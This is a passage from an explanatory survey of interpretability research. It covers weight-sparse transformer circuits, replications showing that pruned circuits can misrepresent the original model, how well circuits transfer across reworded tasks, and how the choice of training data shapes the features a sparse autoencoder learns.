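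They compare their results with the history of retina research, which long relied on simple images like bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so experiments using only bars or grids could not have revealed what those cells do.

### Networks that are sparse from the start

The simplifications so far discard information from a network whose parts overlap. Another approach is to train a network whose parts overlap less, so that pruning distorts it less. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach in November 2025 and presented the work as a poster at ICML 2026.

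Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they gradually lowered the number of weights that could stay non-zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. A short post by one of the researchers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this a very straightforward way to be sure that parts interact sparsely, without the accidental connections described in the previous section. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running such models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models with the same ability.

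They then wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to work out whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string.

To find a circuit, they gave every node i its own mask parameter τᵢ. A node here is very small, such as a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. The mask multiplies the node's activation by a step function:

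xᵢ → xᵢ · H(τᵢ), where H is 1 if τᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise

loss = task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

The constant c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. A step function has no useful slope for training to follow, so the researchers used the slope of a smooth curve instead when they updated the masks. The same mask applies to all prompts and positions. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15 nats, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities the circuit gives the correct token is about 86%. The researchers also rescaled and shifted the circuit's final logits to fit the task better, and they say it's unclear whether this is principled.

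When the mask removes a node, it fixes the node's activation at its average over the pretraining data. This is stricter than the template averages that Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit, and also differs from swapping in activations from a paired prompt. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations between them would never change the part of the model that carries the name forward, so researchers would leave that part out of the circuit. With a pretraining average, the circuit has to include it. Although the average comes from broad data, the pruning loss still depends entirely on prompts from one narrow task.

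### Small circuits, and a correct prediction

Averaged over the tasks, circuits from the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss than circuits from ordinary models with similar pretraining loss. When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes, the rest of the network performed the task badly.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. On the full pretraining data, only some of the circuit's nodes had a single clear meaning. Leaving aside the residual channels, the circuit's main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses only 9 of these, and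 the task doesn't show what the other 32 do.

One of their checks used broad data throughout. The head's query in this circuit looked constant, so they fixed it at a constant value across the whole pretraining distribution. Loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they zeroed the output instead. By the loss-recovered formula, the simplification keeps

1 − 0.000026 / 0.000147 ≈ 82%

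of the benefit. Both numbers are tiny, presumably because very few tokens in a program depend on this head. The check supports the claim about the query, but doesn't test the rest of the circuit.

The best evidence that a narrow circuit can be informative beyond its task comes from a different circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, much like the depth / t calculation in the bracket models. Two opening brackets among the first 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. Two among the first 200 give 0.01, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10 tokens.

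Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat very long nested lists as flat, and would treat a flat list as nested if a comment contained stray opening brackets. Both kinds of input caused the predicted errors. The long lists also caused errors in the model before any pruning, and in ordinary models of similar ability. So a finding from a narrow task held for the whole network on inputs outside that task. The researchers had chosen this circuit and two others for close study because the circuits looked simple, and they spent about a day on each, so the result is weaker evidence about circuits that nobody has examined by hand.

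In their appendix, they are more cautious and concede that the circuits are "not fully faithful" by the standards of causal scrubbing, a stricter test from 2022 that swaps activations between inputs. Researchers who claim that two values of a node mean the same thing should be able to swap them without harming performance, and those who claim that a node is irrelevant should be able to give it any value it takes on pretraining data. The circuits met the first requirement on only some tasks. For the second, fixing a node at its average is a weaker test than trying all its values, and early experiments suggested that the full version was much harder to pass.

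Using the average can push a network into unusual states, but the researchers expect this to damage performance much more often than it improves it. They argue that the average is therefore not so bad, since it should rarely make a circuit look better than it is.

### When pruning changes the mechanism

A replication by Jacob Drori, published in February 2026 as *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, gives reason to doubt that expectation. Drori trained two-layer models on two billion tokens of simple stories and pruned them on three language tasks. The tasks were to pick "he" or "she" to match a name, to pick "him" or "her" in a simplified version of the indirect-object task, and to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary one, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the punctuation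 task, this held for only two of the three sparse models, and by smaller margins.

The circuits also looked interpretable, but several of them didn't describe the original model. One warning sign was that pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that solved the previous section's nonsense version of the pronoun task. The loss covered every token, so the circuit had to score "when" or "is" above everything else in the vocabulary. Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that this circuit is larger than the one for the real task, but 30 nodes is still very few.

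Earlier work on vision tasks gave reason to expect this. Researchers had applied similar masks to networks with random weights and got good performance. The weights were untrained, so the ability must have come from the choice of which parts to keep. Searching for a mask is itself a kind of training, and it has more than enough flexibility to fit a small task. In a model with 10,000 nodes, there are about 10⁸⁷ ways to keep 30 of them, and specifying one takes about 290 bits. Sorting the nonsense task's ten names into two groups takes at most ten bits. Most of the possible circuits do nothing useful, but the search needs to find only one that does.

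In the results that Drori cites, the weights stay random and only the mask is learned. A commenter thought this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that learn well by themselves, but researchers train those subnetworks after finding them.

The circuit for the real pronoun task was misleading in a subtler way. All its attention nodes belong to one head, which in the original model attends strongly from the end of the prompt back to the name. The pruned circuit contains none of that head's query or key nodes, so it attends equally to every token. In a seven-token prompt, the name receives only a seventh of the attention. The circuit still works because the nodes it keeps for carrying information respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Drori argues that this mechanism wasn't available to the original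 model. A researcher who read the circuit would miss the step in which the model finds the name.

Some nodes have different roles in the pruned and original models. One node in the "him" or "her" circuit is negative for female names after pruning, but positive for male names in the original model. Another tracks the gender of the first name after pruning and lowers the logit for "him" when that name is female. It can't have this role in the original model, where its activation at the end of the prompt doesn't depend on the first name. A node in the punctuation circuit appears to detect questions, but its activation in the original model doesn't predict whether a sentence is a question. In each case, a description based on the pruned network would be clear and easy to check on the circuit, but it would be wrong about the original model.

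### One training set, two rules

The most direct test of new inputs used prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him", for Leo. Drori pruned only on prompts in which the two people have opposite genders. Two different rules get all of these right:

| Prompt | Right answer | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
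| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" | him | him | her |

The rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender, and the pruning data contained no such prompts. No number of opposite-gender prompts can show which rule the network uses.

The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones, counting only "him" and "her". Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 runs with a task loss below 0.15. On same-gender prompts, a large cluster of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero. They strongly favored the wrong pronoun, as they would if they relied on the second name. A circuit that had only lost the relevant information would score around 0.5.

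Drori concludes that the original model must have matched the first name. This seems mostly right, since a model that used only the second name couldn't have scored 0.81. The drop from 0.89 suggests that the second name may also have a little influence in the original, in which case pruning turned a minor tendency into the whole mechanism. The 77 circuits passed the same filter on the same task but behaved very differently on a small variation of it, which a researcher who ran the search only once would not have known.

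Many of the pruned circuits reversed their answers when the name Alex replaced Mia. These failures are harder to dismiss than the four-dimensional bracket model's loss of accuracy on more difficult strings, because the change in the inputs is so small.

### Is rescaling to blame?

Drori suspected that layer normalisation made some of this possible. Transformers use it to keep activations at a steady size, and in these models the last such step divides the residual stream by its overall size just before the model calculates its logits. Pruning removes most of what the nodes write to the residual stream, so the total shrinks and the division leaves more of whatever remains. Some invented numbers show the effect:

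| Version | Amount favouring the right answer | Size to divide by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Pruned circuit | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Pruned circuit, original scale kept | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |

The circuit contains only a tenth of the original evidence for the right answer, but after rescaling it appears more confident than the full model. To prevent this, Drori saved the original model's divisors on each batch and used them in the pruned model, as in the last row. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so the rescaling had been lowering the loss considerably in ordinary pruning.

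It's less clear that fixing the divisors makes circuits more faithful. Circuits pruned this way did better on same-gender prompts in a model with 3,072 residual channels but worse in one with 1,024, which surprised Drori. Chance may explain part of the contradiction. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and then used them for all 100 runs, so one unlucky choice could have affected every run. Still, fixing the divisors removes only one way for a circuit to look better than it should. At least one other remains, because the two rules for "him" and "her" fit the pruning data equally well whatever the scale.

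### What the replication counts against

Drori concludes only that this pruning method can produce small, readable circuits that have low task loss but misrepresent the network. The results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea, because a sparse model might well contain simple mechanisms that a better search would find.

The replication also wasn't exact. Gao and colleagues fixed ablated nodes at their pretraining averages, while Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori now thinks that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have led to circuits of about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Drori's models were also trained on stories instead of code and had two layers, compared with eight in most of the OpenAI experiments. So we can't assume that the published circuits have the same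 faults. At least one of them, the list-closing circuit, correctly predicted what the full model would do on new inputs, which Drori's circuits failed to do.

Shortcuts are a bigger concern for the comparison of circuit sizes. It averages over pruned circuits for all the tasks, and the researchers examined only a few circuits by hand. If the search can save nodes by building a shortcut, some of the 16-fold difference could reflect how easily it can build shortcuts in each kind of model. Drori proposes choosing a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

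Finding that measure is difficult. Drori ranked nodes by how much the task loss rises when each is removed, then counted how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit did badly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost all the time and had no clear meaning, so they may only keep the network's activations in their normal range, like a constant offset. A circuit without them could still describe the interesting part of the computation. Drori thought causal scrubbing was on the right track but possibly too strict.

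Gao and colleagues don't seem to have published a formal reply. A commenter on the post reported the opposite ablation result, with smaller circuits from mean ablation than from zero ablation, but still called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp".

Later work also moved away from circuits for single tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses an automated pipeline, like the one in the previous section, to study individual weights in four models: OpenAI's sparse coding model, a sparse and an ordinary model from Drori's project, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. It notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so its role in a single task may be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

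## How far does a circuit carry when its task is reworded or widened?

Drori's pruned circuits often failed when both people in the prompt had the same gender, a very small change to the task. To find out how common such failures are, researchers can widen the inputs from one prompt to one template, then to several templates for the same task, then to several tasks. At each stage, they can check whether a circuit from one set of inputs still works on another.

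Rai and colleagues did this with four tasks that are common in circuit research: indirect object identification, entity binding, addition ("10 + 50 =") and sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of names. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box, such as a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and then has to name the object in one of the boxes. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but skipped a task for any model that did badly on it, so they tested addition only on Llama.

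### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

They wrote 32 variants of the tasks, each with 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. A variant keeps the rule that determines the answer but changes the wording, the difficulty or the kind of thing mentioned. In the indirect-object task, for instance, one variant replaces Mary and John with "Person X" and "Person Y", another adds a third person, and another adds a sentence in the middle. They compared only variants that differ in one of these ways.

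To find the circuits, they used EAP-IG, a method from Hanna and colleagues. It estimates how much each connection between components, or edge, contributes to the right answer. For a prompt x and a corrupted version x′, the score of an edge is roughly

s = (a(x) − a(x′)) · average slope of m with respect to a

where a is the activation that the edge carries and m is the measure of success, here the logit difference. The slope is averaged over several steps between x′ and x. Rai and colleagues averaged each edge's score over the 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges.

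They then tested the circuit from variant i on the prompts of variant j, and compared it with variant j's own circuit:

shortfall = f(circuit j on prompts j) − f(circuit i on prompts j)

Both scores come from the same 200 prompts, so the shortfall can't arise just because variant j is harder.

A small shortfall could still be chance, since another 200 prompts would have given slightly different scores. To estimate this variation, they drew two random samples, with replacement, from a variant's test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences as the variant's noise floor. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was above the noise floors of both variants. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, but on entity binding in Qwen it reached 21.9. They dropped one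 pair with a floor of about 122 points, because the full model hardly beat the empty circuit there, so the denominator of f was close to zero.

That left 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

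Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded. These totals mostly describe entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. No transfers failed in sequence completion.

In the indirect-object task, the circuit for prompts with names failed on prompts with letters, and vice versa, in all three models. On the prompts with letters, GPT-2 small's circuit for names scored 0.56, while its circuit for letters scored 0.83. Other failures were marginal. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth item of a list scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth item, compared with 0.98 for the fourth item's own circuit. The gap of 5.9 points (before rounding) is just above the noise floor of 5.3, but most researchers would call a circuit that scores 0.92 faithful.

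The test is also lenient, because it counts only a shortfall as failure. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight items scored 1.98 on lists of two, far above the two-item circuit's 1.11, and this still passes as a successful transfer. But the test may be too strict in how it sets the noise floor, which holds the circuit fixed and varies only the test prompts. Another 600 discovery prompts might have produced a different circuit, and the noise floor doesn't account for that.

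### The last item in the list

The largest drop that Rai and colleagues discuss comes from entity binding with eight items, where they varied only which box the prompt asks about. These are the scores of Qwen's first-position circuit:

| Position of the item in question | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.27 |

The eighth position's own circuit scored 0.93 on its prompts, so the shortfall there is 0.66. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-position circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results in its appendix show 0.80.)

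Most of the loss comes at the final step, from 0.68 to 0.27. Llama's first-position circuit also drops there, from 0.76 to 0.52, so both models may treat the last item differently from the rest. Testing the Qwen circuit only on positions 1 to 7 would have given little warning of this drop. The average over all eight positions, 0.70, also hides it, which is one reason to report a circuit's worst scores as well as its average.

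In the other direction, Qwen's eighth-position circuit scored 1.22 on the first position, so the pair counts as a one-way transfer. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such cases the mechanism for one variant may include everything the other needs, or the two may be different mechanisms that share some parts. They treat only failure in both directions as strong evidence of different mechanisms.

### A good score from two mechanisms

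If a circuit fails on reworded prompts, the obvious remedy is to include those prompts when searching for it. Rai and colleagues tested what this does in an extreme case, by searching for one circuit on a half-and-half mixture of two tasks. The total stayed at 600 prompts and the circuit at 5% of the edges. For addition and entity binding in Llama, the scores were:

| Circuit from | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
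|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both and even outperforms the entity-binding circuit on entity binding.

Nearly all of the mixed circuit's edges come from the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% are in both, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. Because all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit contains 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it performs no worse on addition. More than half of the addition circuit's edges were therefore either unnecessary or replaceable by edges from the other task.

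The merger happens because each edge's score is averaged over the mixture. Suppose that an edge scores 1 on every addition prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt. In an even mixture its average is 0.5, which is probably enough to put it in the top 5%. The mixture doesn't have to be even. In GPT-2 small, when indirect-object prompts made up only 30% of a mixture with sequence completion, the circuit reached 88% of the score of a dedicated indirect-object circuit. But averaging can also lose rare mechanisms. If only one prompt in 50 used the edge, its average would be 0.02 and it might be left out of the circuit.

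The merger doesn't always happen. With EAP, a cruder method that estimates the slope at a single point, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues saw the merging pattern in seven of nine task pairs with EAP and in all ten with EAP-IG.

The merged circuit is faithful by the usual score, but reading it as a single algorithm would be a mistake. Wider data can raise a circuit's score just by adding mechanisms to the circuit, so a high score on varied prompts is not evidence that one explanation covers them all.

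### Sorting the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before the search and finding a separate circuit for each group. Their version works in four steps:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that makes up 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these patterns to 20 numbers per prompt, and group similar prompts with a standard clustering method.
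4. Search for a circuit within each group as usual.

In GPT-2 small, the method sorted a mixture of indirect-object and sequence-completion prompts into seven groups without access to the task labels, and no group contained both tasks. Random groups of the same data gave circuits that worked on both tasks, as the mixing experiment would predict.

Within a single task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants with no transfer in either direction, the method put 87–100% of prompts in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. The resulting circuits covered different variants clearly in four of these pairs and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups also showed a boundary between variants in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method's circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

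The researchers also had to set the number of groups in the within-task tests to the true number of variants, because the automatic rule produced too many. Someone with ordinary data wouldn't know that number. It is also unclear how to assign a new prompt to a group or how to describe what a group has in common. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test. The groups also depend on the edge scores, so the method will separate two wordings whose scores differ for reasons unrelated to how the model works out the answer.

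### One template, then one prompt

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for differences between templates directly. They took 1,000 prompts for subject-verb agreement, written in various templates, and found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt by itself. They then measured how much every two circuits overlapped, using the Jaccard index:

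J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in at least one)

The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. The researchers also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks, indirect object identification and choosing a later year.

Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because there are endless ways to phrase the task. They also doubt that anyone can reliably steer a model by editing a task circuit, since users will write prompts in templates the researchers never tried. In one case, they patched in a circuit from another prompt to encourage a plural verb, but the model favoured a singular one instead.

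Training with sparse weights didn't solve the problem. As the weights in Gao and colleagues' models became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap may therefore mean only that sparser models have to reuse parts for many purposes.

Although circuits differ so much between templates, *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) found that the usual methods often explain a prompt worse when they use that prompt alone than when they use the whole dataset. In GPT-2 small, circuits limited to 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average when each was found from a single indirect-object prompt, while one circuit found from the whole dataset recovered about 65%. Wu and Barez attribute this partly to noise in the slopes, which gives some irrelevant edges high scores on any one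 prompt. Averaging over many prompts removes much of this noise.

In one example, the circuit found from a prompt failed on that prompt, but circuits found from paraphrases succeeded on it. The paraphrases evidently used enough of the same components, which the search method had missed in the original. So when circuits from two wordings differ, at least part of the difference can come from the search method rather than the network.

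Wu and Barez therefore use best-of-N sampling, which tries several candidate circuits and keeps the best. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this gave circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges that recovered about 60% of its performance on a question, on average. But each circuit is chosen using a single prompt, which leaves no held-out prompts to test whether it scored well by chance. Paraphrases of that prompt would be the natural substitute.

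Scores on single prompts are also unstable. On one marketing question, the model's margin for the right answer (its probability minus the average of the three wrong ones) was −0.04. With a corrupted question it was −0.16, and with the circuit 0.10. The usual score is then

f = (0.10 + 0.16) / (−0.04 + 0.16) ≈ 2.2

because the denominator is so small. Wu and Barez replace f with a score that treats overshoot as an error and can't leave the range from 0 to 1:

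1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(∅)|, 1)

Here m(∅) is the model's result on the corrupted question. The circuit's error of 0.14 is larger than the denominator of 0.12, so its new score is 0. Wu and colleagues found the same instability in subject-verb agreement. For one prompt, f was within 0.27 of its ideal value of 1 for a 31-edge circuit, but about 80 away for a larger one. They found that such extremes usually come from small denominators, not from missing important edges. Poor scores on individual prompts are therefore weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they seem.

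### Different edges, same computation

A change in the circuit may not mean that the network does something different on the new prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this by changing the words in a task while keeping the rule for finding the answer the same. The model sees five words, a target word, ten distracting words, and the first five words again, and should then repeat the target. The researchers drew all the words in a prompt from one of four frequency bands, so some prompts used rarer words than others.

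The researchers searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used four sets of words, plus a fifth, mixed set as a control. Three searches per set in each model gave 75 circuits. The search method goes through the edges one at a time and removes each edge whose removal barely changes the model's output.

The circuits differed by band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 0.385 on average, and two from different bands by 0.366. This difference is statistically reliable but tiny compared with the variation between repeated searches on the same band.

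Three further tests suggested that the differences in edges didn't matter much to the computation:

- The researchers started with the edges that all five sets of words had in common, then added the edges that only one band's circuit contained. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. Edges that did something special for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words.
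- Edges that appeared in at least three of the five circuits were enough to recover almost all of the full circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model, which was poor at the task anyway.
- They copied the model's internal activations at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

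To check that they would have noticed a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one opening token, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to recall an answer from a memorised table. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In these models, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

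The results also depend on how strictly researchers score the circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even connections that the search removed, and a rule that loose would make almost any circuit appear to transfer. In the largest model, the connections common to all five sets had an accuracy of 0.12 when tested alone and about 0.97 under the looser rule.

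The study covers one family of fairly small models and applies only some of its tests to its second task, subject-verb agreement. It also doesn't rule out differences at particular positions in the prompt, because its circuits either keep an edge at every position or remove it everywhere.

### Overlap and transfer

Setting the two studies side by side shows how poorly overlap predicts transfer:

| Comparison | Edge overlap | Does the circuit transfer? |
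|---|---|---|
| Adding two or three numbers, Llama (Rai and colleagues) | 0.36 | Yes, without loss |
| Names or letters for people, GPT-2 small (Rai and colleagues) | 0.30 | In neither direction |
| Three people or an extra sentence, Llama (Rai and colleagues) | 0.47 | In neither direction |
| Rarer or commoner words, Pythia-1.4b (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*) | 0.37 | Mostly |
| Copying or recalling, small transformers (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*) | 0.21 | No |

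For comparison, Rai and colleagues found an overlap of 0.58 between circuits from two halves of the same variant, and 0.026 between random sets of edges. The addition circuits overlap less than the circuits for three people and an extra sentence, yet only the addition circuits transfer. A network can have several routes to the same result, and two searches may then keep different ones. Two circuits can also share most of their important edges but differ in a few that are necessary for one kind of prompt.

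The near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues found between templates is therefore not enough to show that GPT-2 small has two mechanisms for subject-verb agreement. It is stronger evidence than the differences between frequency bands, because circuits within each group of templates closely matched and random variation in the search can't easily explain such a sharp division. The decisive test would be to score the circuits from one group on the prompts of the other, but their main results don't include it.

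Transfer isn't a perfect guide either. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the more common words, but circuits from the common words were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger and including most of the edges in the others. Something similar could explain many of the 86 one-way pairs, if easy prompts reveal only part of a mechanism that harder prompts use in full.

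Successful transfer can also mislead, since the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding passes on both tasks but contains two mechanisms. The test on band-specific edges suggests a way to check for this. If edges found only in the addition circuit improve addition and do nothing for entity binding, the circuit holds two mechanisms. If they improve both tasks about equally, the difference in edges is weak evidence that the computations differ.

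## Do learned features depend on the data they were trained on?

Circuits consist of heads and connections that the network already has, so the data affect only which of them a search keeps. With a sparse autoencoder, the data affect the parts themselves, because the autoencoder learns its features in a second round of training, on text that researchers choose. Researchers also choose the text in which they look for examples to work out what each feature means.

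### One neuron, several meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) already showed the trouble with choosing examples. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, can turn a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers wanted to know whether each number, or neuron, stood for a concept. They picked a neuron, found the ten sentences in a dataset that gave it the highest values, and looked for a common theme.

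The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. The top sentences from a collection of novels described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had a simple explanation of the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

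Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which were top tens and which were random samples. For 25 neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top tens and 14% of the random samples. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the 768-dimensional space produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a clear pattern is weak evidence that the model uses a direction to represent it.

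Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and share a topic. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest cluster along one direction may be questions about songs in one dataset and dates in another. Some directions were more consistent across datasets. In any single dataset, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, in which the word became more or less common as the neuron's value rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, though this is still far above chance.

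BERT is an old model, and these were its neurons rather than trained features. But researchers still label features by their top examples, so they could make the same mistake.

### How training fills a dictionary

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run the model on a large collection of text and record the activation vector x at one layer for every token. They then train the autoencoder to lower its average loss over these tokens, where the loss for each token is the squared error of the rebuilt vector x̂ plus λ times the total strength of the features.

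Each feature also has an output direction, which the autoencoder multiplies by the feature's strength and adds to x̂. Researchers usually fix the length of these directions at 1. Otherwise, training could shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without making the features sparser.

Researchers set the number of features in advance, so the features compete for places in the dictionary. Suppose that a concept occurs in a share p of the training tokens. Whenever it occurs, a feature of strength h for it lowers the squared error by g and adds λh to the penalty. Ignoring overlap with other features, it lowers the average loss by

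p · (g − λh)

Here are some invented numbers:

| Concept | Share of tokens (p) | Net saving when it occurs (g − λh) | Reduction in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common concept | 1 in 100 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Rare concept, general text | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.00005 |
| Rare concept, specialised text | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 |

If a dictionary has room for only one more feature, training it on general text will add the common concept, while training it on specialised text will add the rare one, even though the network is the same. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) describes an earlier search that found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places like coffee shops. According to an estimate from that earlier work, a dictionary may need a billion features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

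We can judge a finished dictionary by how closely x̂ matches x, how much the model's predictions change when x̂ replaces x, and whether the features help with a task such as detecting or changing a behaviour. Of these, the loss above directly rewards only the first.

### Trained on the task or on web text

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) trained sparse autoencoders at every point of GPT-2 small's circuit for the indirect-object task. They trained some only on task prompts and others on OpenWebText, then compared the resulting dictionaries on the task.

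They also needed a standard to compare these with, so they built a dictionary by hand. It describes each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which of the two comes first. For each value v of an attribute, such as "the indirect object is Mary", the feature is

u_v = average of x over prompts with value v − average of x over all prompts

To rebuild an activation, they added the three relevant features to the overall average. To change Mary to another name, they subtracted one feature and added another. The model then gave the same answer as it did with real activations from the edited prompt more than 80% of the time, except for edits to the subject's name, which were hard to score.

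When reconstructions replaced the real activations, the task-trained dictionaries preserved the logit difference clearly less well than the hand-built ones, though the gap was not disastrous. The web-trained dictionaries did notably worse still. Most of them had recovered between 40% and 90% of the loss on web text, relative to mean ablation, but that is weak evidence of how well they preserve the choice between two names.

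The difference was larger when Makelov and colleagues used the features to edit the model's behaviour. For each prompt, they searched for a few features to remove or add that would bring the activation as close as possible to one from a prompt with the desired attribute. With task-trained dictionaries, changing two to six features was enough to switch the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. With web-trained dictionaries, it often took 32 or more, and the edit sometimes removed nearly everything in the reconstruction.

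For comparison, they trained further dictionaries on the task with the output directions frozen at random values. These allowed about as much control as the web-trained dictionaries. So on this test, directions learned from web text were no more useful than random ones in an autoencoder whose other parts were trained on the task. But the researchers didn't tune the training thoroughly, so a better web-trained dictionary may well exist.

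Although the web-trained features gave poor control, many of those active on task prompts had clear descriptions. These were qualitatively similar to the descriptions of the task-trained features and fitted what Wang and colleagues had found about the heads. Makelov and colleagues give only anecdotal evidence of what the features do on ordinary text, because a rigorous test is hard to design.

Training on the task alone also had problems. In one of the heads that copy the right name, the vectors that determine where the head attends carry the names of both the subject and the indirect object, and removing either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet the task-trained dictionaries found many features for individual indirect objects and few for subjects. The vectors for indirect objects are slightly longer, so leaving them out would increase the squared error more. As the researchers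 shortened those vectors, more features for subjects appeared. A dictionary trained only on task data can therefore still miss something the model uses because something else in the same activation is larger.

### Chat text and the refusal direction

The name task is artificial. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, chose a behaviour that matters more for safety, the refusal of harmful requests. They studied Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model, and trained two autoencoders at the same layer with the same settings. One used 400 million tokens of the Pile and the other 400 million tokens of LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each had 32,768 features. They then tested both on both kinds of text:

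| Trained on | Tested on | Active features per token | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% | 0.502 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% | 0.280 |
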